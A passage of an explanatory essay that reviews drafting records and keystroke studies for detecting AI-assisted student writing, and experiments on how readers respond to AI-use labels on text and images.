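Two widely used products record drafting. Students can turn on Grammarly Authorship in Google Docs, Microsoft Word or the course platform Canvas. Turnitin Clarity is an online editor for assignments, and the University of Hong Kong's *Student Writing Assignments in Turnitin Clarity* explains that its students must draft in the editor. Word processors also keep earlier versions of a document, and researchers use software that logs every keystroke.

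| Record | What a teacher can see |
|---|---|
| Grammarly Authorship | Text colored by source, total writing time, number of sessions and a replay, if the student shares the report |
| Turnitin Clarity | Writing time beside the class average, a replay, pasted passages and, if the school enables it, chats with a built-in AI assistant |
| Version history | Dated versions, in which a large paste appears as a sudden jump in length |
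| Keystroke log | Times of key presses and releases, normally summarized by software |

Grammarly sorts text by whether the student typed it, pasted it, generated it with AI, changed it with AI or corrected its spelling and grammar. In a hands-on test, Tech & Learning's *Grammarly Authorship* found that the tool correctly identified typed text, AI text and pasted quotations. It didn't detect that the quotations were in quotation marks and cited, so a teacher still has to read the pasted passages.

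Clarity's totals need similar care because they don't show whether pasted words are still in the essay. Turnitin calculates the final word count by adding the typed and pasted words and subtracting those the student removed. A student who typed 900 words, pasted 300 and removed 400 would have an 800-word essay that might or might not contain pasted text. To find out, the teacher has to look at the individual pastes. Turnitin's *Feature Deep Dive* explains that the report shows whether each pasted passage stayed the same or changed. This makes Clarity useful for an output rule as well as a process rule, at least for pasted text.

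Clarity's writing time can understate a student's effort because it counts only active work, such as typing and selecting text. A student who reads and thinks for an hour and then writes quickly could seem to have made less effort than the class average.

### What the record proves

A complete and genuine drafting record proves that somebody entered certain text into a document, in a certain way and at a certain time. It doesn't prove that the ideas were the typist's, or that the account's owner was typing. Here is how several ways of writing an essay would probably look to a teacher:

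| How the student works | Detector | Drafting record |
|---|---|---|
| Writes alone | Usually no flag | Typing, pauses and revisions |
| Writes alone, then has AI polish the essay | Often a flag | A full draft, followed by AI edits or a paste |
| Pastes in a chatbot's essay | Usually a flag | One large paste |
| Copies a chatbot's essay by hand from another screen | Usually a flag | Typing, perhaps unusually steady |
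| Gets the argument from a chatbot and writes it up alone | Usually no flag | Typing, pauses and revisions |

The drafting record is most useful when a student wrote an essay and then had AI polish it. A detector can't distinguish that essay from one that AI drafted, but the earlier draft shows that the student had already written it. The record is least useful when a student borrowed the argument from AI, because the drafting looks the same as independent work. Its usefulness falls in between when a student retyped AI text by hand. The record then contains no paste, but the typing rhythm may be a clue.

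Software can also simulate typing, so a plausible replay doesn't prove that a person typed the text. A drafting record, like a developer's session records in Git AI, is more convincing if the person it describes can't alter it.

### How reliable keystroke evidence is

People who compose as they type tend to pause before difficult words and sentences, while people who copy can keep a steadier pace. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) measures this as the correlation between the complexity of the text and the pause before it, which is typically 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying.

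Condrey then tested software with seven typing measures on data from 4,971 writers, always judging writers whose data it hadn't trained on. It achieved an AUC of 0.83 against several kinds of copying and faked typing. This means that if it compared one genuine session with one copied or faked session, it would rank them correctly 83 percent of the time. That is useful for research but weak evidence for a disciplinary hearing. (Condrey works for Writerslogic, a company in this field.)

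Roh, Kumar and Ngo (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes*, had 69 university students in Korea write answers themselves, paraphrase ChatGPT's answers and copy ChatGPT's answers word for word. This is how well their most accurate model recognized each kind, compared with 18 people who saw only the text:

| Kind of writing | Correctly identified from keystrokes | Correctly identified by people |
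|---|---|---|
| The student's own | 95% | 69% |
| Paraphrased from ChatGPT | 83% | 42% |
| Copied from ChatGPT | 100% | 49% |

The software mistook 15 percent of the paraphrased writing for the student's own. It also misclassified about 5 percent of the honest writing, which would mean about 10 false accusations in a course with 200 honest students. These results relied on timing features, whose accuracy fell below 72 percent when Roh and colleagues trained models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, or the reverse.

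Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, found a similar pattern. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of cheating that the software catches. Their best software scored 97 out of 100 on writers who weren't in its training data. But that test combined four datasets, and the two largest involved ordinary retyping, not AI. The same type of software scored 90 on copied ChatGPT answers and 76 on paraphrased ones. A different model scored 87 on the paraphrased answers but did worse in most other tests.

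When Mehta and colleagues trained the software on the two ordinary typing datasets and tested it on the AI-assisted ones, it scored only about 72 and tended to classify nearly everyone the same way. The models that were otherwise most accurate failed to detect almost all simulated typing until the researchers retrained them on examples of it. The retrained models detected all of the simulated typing in the test, but the same generator had produced the training examples, so typing simulated by another method might still have gone undetected.

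These studies don't show that keystroke software wrongly flags fewer honest writers than the best text detectors do. The tests differed too much for a direct comparison, but a 5 percent error rate on honest writing is no better than what Karr and colleagues found for Pangram and GPTZero on older abstracts. The advantage of a drafting record is that a student and a teacher can replay it and discuss a particular paste or revision. A school loses most of that advantage if it reduces the record to a "suspicious typing" score.

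### What recording costs students

Drafting records expose false starts, working hours and sometimes conversations with an AI assistant. Raw keystroke timing can also identify people. Mehta and colleagues cite research that picked one person out of 1,000 from about 100 keystrokes. Condrey suggests rounding the times to 5 milliseconds to make identification harder, but modeled the effect on privacy rather than measuring it.

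Recording can discourage cheating. Roh and colleagues cite a study of an introductory programming course in which keystroke logging reduced students' reported temptation to plagiarize and slightly reduced actual plagiarism. Most students viewed the system positively, but some reported more anxiety and worried about their privacy.

Students with disabilities or unusual working habits have more reason to worry. In *Trying out Grammarly Authorship Beta*, the college writing teacher Anna Mills reports that an early version of Authorship labeled dictated text as pasted from another source. A student who dictates because typing is painful would have seemed to paste the whole essay. Condrey lists other people whose typing the software could misinterpret, including those with motor impairments, blind people who use screen readers, and people writing in a second language. Non-native writers could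 therefore have trouble with both kinds of evidence. One large study that Condrey cites found negligible differences between demographic groups, but Condrey didn't test this.

Honest students can also get reports that don't class all their text as typed. *How Grammarly Launders AI-Generated Content* (Plagiarism Today, 2025) includes a report that classed 92 percent of one of the site's own articles as typed. Of the rest, 3 percent had spelling and grammar corrections, 2 percent was a quotation from a news article, and 3 percent was "unknown", which turned out to be the writer's own first sentence, pasted from another editor. A school that required 95 percent typed text would have failed this article, even though no part of the report indicated AI writing.

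Such a report shows a corrected comma and a generated paragraph in the same overview. Its separate categories make it better than a single "AI used" label, but only if teachers look beyond the headline percentage.

Grammarly advertises the report as a way for students to prove they wrote their essays, and stresses in *Authorship* that students decide when to share it. But they may soon feel pressure to do so. If most of a class attaches a report, a student who doesn't will look suspicious, much as a photograph without Content Credentials would if nearly all cameras added them. A student who wrote the essay in a notebook, or forgot to turn the software on, would then have to prove their innocence without a report.

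With Clarity, the school controls the record. Turnitin lets students see their own Writing Report only if the teacher allows it. A student who can't see the report can't correct a misunderstanding before the teacher acts on it. UCLA tried Clarity for two terms in 2026, but UCLA's *Turnitin Clarity* doesn't yet include any findings.

### Why teachers want drafts, and the case for asking questions

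Goldbach, who spent a decade building plagiarism-detection software, says a detector's score is hard to use in a hearing because it gives the student nothing specific to answer. In a plagiarism case, a university could show the matching sentence and its publication date, but a detector's score has no source to match. According to Token Runner, a third of the AI cases that reached hearing boards at Washington State between 2023 and 2025 ended in "not responsible" because the detector was the only evidence.

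Recorded drafts let a teacher see that a paragraph was added all at once and ask where it came from, and the student can point to notes or an earlier version. Karr and colleagues recommend considering drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the author's explanation together, and treating a detector's score as at most one input. Drafts also help with teaching because they show where a student got stuck.

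Many teachers mainly want to know whether a student understands the subject, and an essay's history is only indirect evidence of that. Schnell argues that teachers should collect new evidence by questioning the student. A teacher could ask why the essay uses a particular example, change one of its assumptions, or ask the student to apply the argument to a new case, basing each question on the previous answer. This avoids a weakness of STOC's author videos, which don't let viewers ask questions.

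An oral exam might not catch a student who got the argument from a chatbot and then learned it thoroughly. That may not matter if the course is meant to teach the argument, but if its rules forbid AI, the student has still broken them. A student who understands the work can also do badly in the exam because of nervousness or poor spoken English.

Supervised writing is better evidence that a student can write without AI, but it puts slow writers at a disadvantage and leaves little time for research or revision. Some supervised work still seems necessary. Goldbach cites research that England's higher education regulator published in November 2026, based on the views of 244 staff and 91 students. It found that many unsupervised assessments "can be completed to a high standard using AI tools" with little engagement from the student.

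The main obstacle to oral exams is time. Examining 200 students for 15 minutes each would take 50 hours for one assignment. A teacher could question only those whose essays or drafts raised doubts, but that would single out students with unusual styles or working habits. Choosing some students at random as well would make an invitation to talk about an essay seem less like an accusation.

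## What readers infer from AI labels

People who see a labeled article or photograph usually can't question its maker the way a teacher can question a student about an essay, so they have to guess what the label implies. Researchers have tested many of these guesses in experiments, though mostly by comparing a label with no label.

### Trust in people who disclose AI use

In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments on whether people trust someone less after learning that the person used AI. The tasks ranged from communications and analysis to art, and the people disclosing AI use included supervisors, subordinates and professors. Disclosure lowered trust whether it was voluntary or mandatory. Trust fell less, but still fell, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

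Softer wording didn't remove it either. According to University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, trust still fell when the statement limited AI's role to proofreading, or added that a person had reviewed the output. This doesn't mean that proofreading cost as much trust as full generation, only that it cost some. It is still bad news for process labels, which apply even when AI's help was trivial. (The AI reviewers that Leysen and colleagues tested were more lenient about polishing.)

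Trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the AI use, which gives authors a reason to disclose it if exposure is likely enough. Suppose that an author loses *d* units of trust by disclosing AI use and *e* units if someone else exposes it, and that the chance of exposure is *q*. An author who stays silent loses *qe* on average, so disclosing is better only if *q* is greater than *d*/*e*. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure, the chance of exposure has to be above 50 percent. A detector might catch an author who left AI paragraphs in an article, but hardly anyone could tell if the author had deleted them. A process rule therefore relies on the honesty of people who are unlikely to be caught if they stay silent.

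*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Rae in which labeling creators as AI users made them seem less qualified and less hardworking, but didn't change how much readers trusted the quality of the text.

The penalty may also depend on how common the label is. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment with Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by people. Suspicion of AI lowered trust when readers thought the profiles were a mixture of human and AI writing, but not when the researchers told them that AI had written every profile. If nearly every work carried a process label, the label might harm honest authors less, but readers would also learn less from it.

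### "Assisted", "edited" and "generated"

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested news headlines on readers in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" made headlines seem less accurate, even when they were true or a person had written them. In a second study, they gave readers different definitions of the label. Readers became skeptical under the strongest definition, in which AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. Altay and Gilardi concluded that people who see only the words "AI-generated" assume full automation. They couldn't separate the effect of AI choosing the topic from that of AI writing the article, though readers' answers suggested that the writing mattered more.

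This supports the photographers who complained about "Made with AI" before Meta reworded the label. If readers take a short label to mean that AI did everything, it will mislead them about most works that people and AI made together.

Akpinar and colleagues tested a more precise description. They recruited 69 people with knowledge of machine learning and showed them abstracts of research papers in three versions: the original, one that a language model had edited, and one that the model had generated from the rest of the paper. About half of the readers learned which version they were seeing. The others had to guess, and were right in 35 of 98 cases, close to the one in three expected from chance. The scores below show average trust on a scale from −2 to 2:

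| Version | Readers had to guess | Readers knew the version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 | +0.40 |
| AI-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 | +0.55 |
| AI-generated | 0.51 | 0.54 | +0.03 |

Readers who knew which version they were reading trusted the AI-edited abstracts about as much as the human-written ones, and the AI-generated ones somewhat less. When they saw all three versions side by side, labeled by origin, they strongly preferred the edited one. This suggests that at least some readers distinguish "edited" from "generated" if they are told which one applies.

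With so few readers, differences of this size could be partly due to chance. All the participants had used language models, so they may have been unusually tolerant of AI editing. The prompt also told the model to rewrite the abstract, so "edited" was a generous description that could apply to a text with little of its original wording left.

Members of the public may disagree about how much AI editing needs a label. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) discussed AI images with 18 people in five focus groups. A few thought filters and enhanced backgrounds needed no label. Others wanted a label for every AI edit, because even a subtle one could change a picture's meaning. Some suggested a separate label such as "edited with AI", though one person worried that this would make the system too complicated.

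None of these studies tested the word "assisted" against the other two. The closest result is that people were trusted less after they admitted to AI proofreading. This is compatible with the high ratings for AI-edited abstracts, because readers can think less of an author for using AI and still trust the edited text.

### One line or a full explanation

A longer disclosure could explain exactly what AI did. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tested detailed disclosures with 40 people on and around a research campus. Each person read four short news articles with no disclosure, then eight more with either one-line or detailed disclosures, half describing low AI involvement and half high. The analysis covers 34 people, because the other six hadn't noticed or read a disclosure in at least one session, even though the instructions told them to.

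| Disclosure | Trust in the article (3 to 15) | Articles whose source readers checked | Would subscribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.26 | 31% | 50% |
| One line | 10.43 | 42% | 44% |
| Detailed | 9.94 | 46% | 28% |

The one-line disclosure barely lowered trust. The detailed one significantly lowered trust in lifestyle articles but not in political ones. The level of AI involvement made little difference to trust, but it may have affected subscriptions. With detailed disclosures, 33 percent of readers would subscribe after reading low-AI articles and 22 percent after high-AI articles. Only the 22 percent figure was significantly below the 50 percent for articles with no disclosure.

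Prajod and colleagues conclude that detail reduces trust, but their detailed statements also described more AI use. For articles with low AI involvement, the short statement mentioned only "an extra layer to the editing process", while the long one mentioned structuring the content, refining the language and suggesting fact-checks. Readers may have reacted to these extra tasks rather than to the length. The long statement also seems to have overstated the AI's role, since the team had asked ChatGPT for only "very small tweaks" to those articles.

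The order could matter too, because everyone read the articles that had no disclosure before the others. More source-checking isn't clearly a sign of distrust, since 22 people said in interviews that they had checked a source out of interest in the topic, and 19 mentioned trust.

Twenty-two of the 34 participants preferred the detailed disclosure, even though it seems to have made people less willing to subscribe. Of the 11 who preferred one line, eight suggested a short notice that readers could open for more information. Instagram's "AI info" label works roughly like this, but people very rarely open it, so the short notice has to be accurate by itself.

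### LinkedIn posts that AI changed without a label

Joos and colleagues tested what happens when AI changes a text and nobody discloses it. They took six real LinkedIn posts from before 2020 and had two AI models alter each one with four different prompts, which gave 48 altered posts. Then 214 people each rated one original and three altered posts, with no labels.

The altered posts scored 0.016 points higher for trustworthiness on a five-point scale (95 percent confidence interval −0.093 to 0.125). The difference in how transparent the posts seemed was just as small. When readers later judged whether AI had altered a post, they were right 49 percent of the time, wrong 38 percent of the time and otherwise didn't know. They tended to assume a person had written the posts.

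Together with Schilke and Reimann's results, this suggests that people lose trust because they know or suspect that someone used AI, not because AI editing makes the text seem worse. The two studies used different materials, so the comparison is indirect. Six posts are also too few to represent everything people write on LinkedIn.

One prompt told the model to add an idea that wasn't in the original post. Readers rated these posts 0.23 points more trustworthy than posts the model had simply refined, although no person had supplied or checked the new idea. This is a good reason to disclose added content separately from changes in wording. Joos and colleagues describe four stages of AI involvement, which can be matched to the two kinds of label:

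| What AI does | Process label | Output label |
|---|---|---|
| Helps with ideas or an outline before a person writes the post | Applies | Applies only if borrowed ideas count |
| Rewords a person's draft | Applies | Applies if wording counts |
| Adds an idea or a line to a person's draft | Applies | Applies if it passes the threshold |
| Expands a short instruction into a whole post | Applies | Applies |

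### How content was made and whether it misleads

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, distinguish "process-based" labels, which describe how content was made, from "harm-based" labels, which warn that it might mislead. Their process-based category is broader than "process label" as used here, because it includes "AI-generated", which most people would read as a description of the finished image. Harm-based labels are closer to what Meta's Oversight Board wanted, because they can apply to deceptive pictures made without AI.

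The team ran two survey experiments in late 2023 with a total of 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post with a misleading AI image, either labeled or unlabeled. They said how likely they were to share it, did some unrelated tasks, and then said whether they believed its claim.

In the first experiment, the "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of the unlabeled group to its 44th percentile. A label describing the media as "altered, manipulated, or fabricated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations, and one with the heading "False" lowered it by 0.23. The "AI-generated" label had no significant effect on people's willingness to share the post, but the other labels reduced it.

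In the second experiment, a label with both "generated using artificial intelligence" and "could mislead people" lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. The AI label by itself again had no significant effect on sharing.

Readers also used the AI label to judge whether the post was true. In the second experiment, they rated it more helpful for this than the label warning that the image could mislead them. Taking the AI label as a sign that a post was false worked because every image in both experiments was misleading, but it would be wrong for a real photograph labeled because AI had removed a speck of dust.

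These experiments compared "generated using artificial intelligence" with "edited or digitally altered", but not with "edited using AI", so they can't show whether people would treat an AI-edited picture more leniently than a generated one. Wittenberg and colleagues also measured what people said they would share, which may differ from what people actually share on a busy feed.

### True claims doubted and false claims believed

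Höltervennhoff and colleagues added the cases that Wittenberg and colleagues had left out. In April 2025, they showed 24 posts to each of 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Half of the posts had AI images and half had human-made ones, and in each half, six claims were true and six were false. One group saw no labels, a second saw correct labels on all the AI images, and a third saw some wrong labels. The two groups with labels differed from the group without them as follows:

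| Post | Correct judgments in the groups with labels |
|---|---|
| False claim with an AI image | More |
| True claim with an AI image | Fewer |
| False claim with a human-made image | Fewer |
| True claim with a human-made image | No significant change |

People seem to have treated a label as a sign that the claim was false, and a missing label as a sign that it was true. Labels helped slightly with false claims that had AI images. People rejected these claims 84.9 percent of the time when the image had a label and 82.1 percent of the time when it didn't, so labeling would prevent about 28 mistakes per 1,000 views of such claims.

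To measure the overall effect, the team used a standard score for telling true claims from false ones:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of true claims that a person accepts, *F* is the share of false claims they accept, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For someone with no general tendency to accept or reject claims, that would be a fall from about 59 to 58 percent correct. The difference was barely statistically significant, so the best conclusion is that labels didn't improve people's judgment overall.

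The third group is especially relevant to process labels because a third of its human-made images had an "AI-generated" label. Like the portrait whose AI background the photographer cropped out, these images contained nothing made by AI. This group's accuracy on human-made images didn't differ significantly from that of the group with correct labels. But each person saw only two such images with true claims and two with false ones, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

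A third of the AI images in this group had no label. People in the group were worse at rejecting false claims with AI images than people who saw every AI image labeled. This result matters because Indicator's test showed that platforms often leave AI images unlabeled.

The effect on unlabeled content may not extend to text. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi found no such effect with headlines. Their own survey was also artificial, because half the images were AI-generated and the researchers had rewritten some captions to make them true.

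Correct labels don't necessarily convince people that the labeling works. Of the people who saw only correct labels, 67 percent thought they had noticed unlabeled AI images, and 49 percent thought some human-made images had been wrongly labeled. Even so, about three quarters of those who saw labels in the survey wanted them on real platforms.

### Why labels barely change persuasion

Labels seem to matter less when AI makes an argument. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write arguments for four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read one argument, which was labeled as written by an expert AI model, labeled as written by a human policy expert, or left unlabeled.

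The arguments raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. It also had no significant effect on how accurate the message seemed or whether people would share it. Of those who saw the label, 94.6 percent believed that AI had written the message, so they hadn't ignored it.

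*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports an experiment with a random sample of 3,861 British adults. Participants read a news article about a universal basic income, and half saw a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy. It didn't change support for the policy or general concern about misinformation. The drop in perceived accuracy was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, so the effect may shrink as people become more familiar with the technology.

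These results don't necessarily conflict with those for images. The origin of a photograph matters because the photograph is evidence that something happened, whereas readers can assess the reasons in an argument regardless of who wrote them. Gallegos and colleagues make a similar point about the logical, fact-based style of AI messages, and suggest that labels might matter more for personal or emotional appeals. They also chose policies on which few people had strong opinions, so their results may not apply to more familiar disputes.

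Choosing between a process label and an output label may hardly affect how many people a policy argument persuades, but it could still affect what readers think of the author.

### Showing which part of a picture came from AI

Most of these labels apply to a whole work, but *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk and Karahalios, 2026) presents a prototype social media feed in which creators can outline the parts of an image that AI made or changed. Creators can also name the technique, explain its purpose and attach the original picture or the prompts. Viewers can read this record or blur the marked areas, with the creator's explanation on top.

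This design can show both the process and what remains of it in the finished work. A photographer who cropped out an AI background could describe that step in the record and leave the picture unmarked. But LeeYouk and Karahalios didn't test such a case.

They tested the system with 15 creators and 15 viewers, using images related to the conflict between the United States and Iran. The creators played the role of a magazine editor and had descriptions of how reporters had used AI. They still disagreed about what to mark:

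| Image | Marked nearly all of it | Marked part of it | Marked nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An airstrike that AI generated entirely | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| A photograph of graves that AI enhanced | 4 | 4 | 7 |

For the airstrike, only the first answer describes the image correctly. The photograph of graves is harder, because an AI color change can affect every pixel without changing what the picture shows. A detailed form can also produce false disclosures that look precise, even when nobody is trying to deceive. For example, one creator selected "audio cleanup" for three still images.

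The 15 viewers saw nine posts with original, partly AI-made and fully AI-generated images. Afterwards, they rated the credibility of one example of each kind. Out of 5, the original averaged 4.27, the partly AI-made example 2.33 and the fully AI-generated one 1.53. This suggests that viewers distinguished partial from full AI involvement, but the images also showed different things, which may have affected the ratings. Twelve viewers said they understood how creators had used AI.

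In 26 of 135 ratings, viewers were comfortable with the disclosure but had little trust in the image's authenticity. That is a reasonable response to an accurate label on an invented scene, so lower trust in a picture doesn't always mean the label has failed.

The study shows that people can use such a system. It doesn't show that marking regions works better than a simple label, because no group saw the same posts with a simple label. The marks are also easy to abuse. LeeYouk and Karahalios warn that someone could generate a whole image and admit only to removing a small object. Their automated detector would be a weak check on this, since it can't locate AI edits. In their tests, it recognized 73 percent of fully generated images but only 35 percent of partly edited ones.

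### A fair test of process labels and output labels

To compare the two labeling rules fairly, researchers would need to know the complete history of each work and include some works whose makers used AI but kept nothing from it. Without such works, the two rules would produce the same labels.

Each participant would browse a feed that follows one of the two rules. To separate the effect of the rule from that of the wording, half the participants under each rule would see a vague label such as "AI info", and the other half would see an explicit one, either "The maker used AI while working on this" or "This contains AI-made material". The finished works would be the same in all four groups, and each feed would include true and false claims.

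After each work, participants would estimate how likely it was that the maker had used AI and how much of the finished work came from it. The researchers could compare these estimates with how the work was actually made, whether or not it was labeled. They would also ask participants whether the claim was true and whether the maker seemed trustworthy. Measuring trust alone wouldn't be enough, because a label can increase trust by hiding AI use or reduce it by reporting AI use accurately.

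The experiment would have to be large. If each person gave one answer, detecting a difference of *δ* standard deviations between two groups with 80 percent power would take about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *δ*²

people per group. For a difference of 0.13, about the gap in belief that Wittenberg and colleagues found between "AI-generated" and "Manipulated", that is about 930 people per group, or 3,700 for all four. Asking each person about several works would reduce the number.

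None of the experiments described here made this comparison, because none included a work whose maker had used AI and then discarded everything it produced, with a label that said so. The invented example of 1,000 works relied on the assumption that all readers take a process label to mean that AI content remains. The finding that people read "AI-generated" as full automation makes that assumption plausible for short labels, but it doesn't show how many people would make the same mistake after reading a longer label such as "AI generated a background, which the photographer cropped out".
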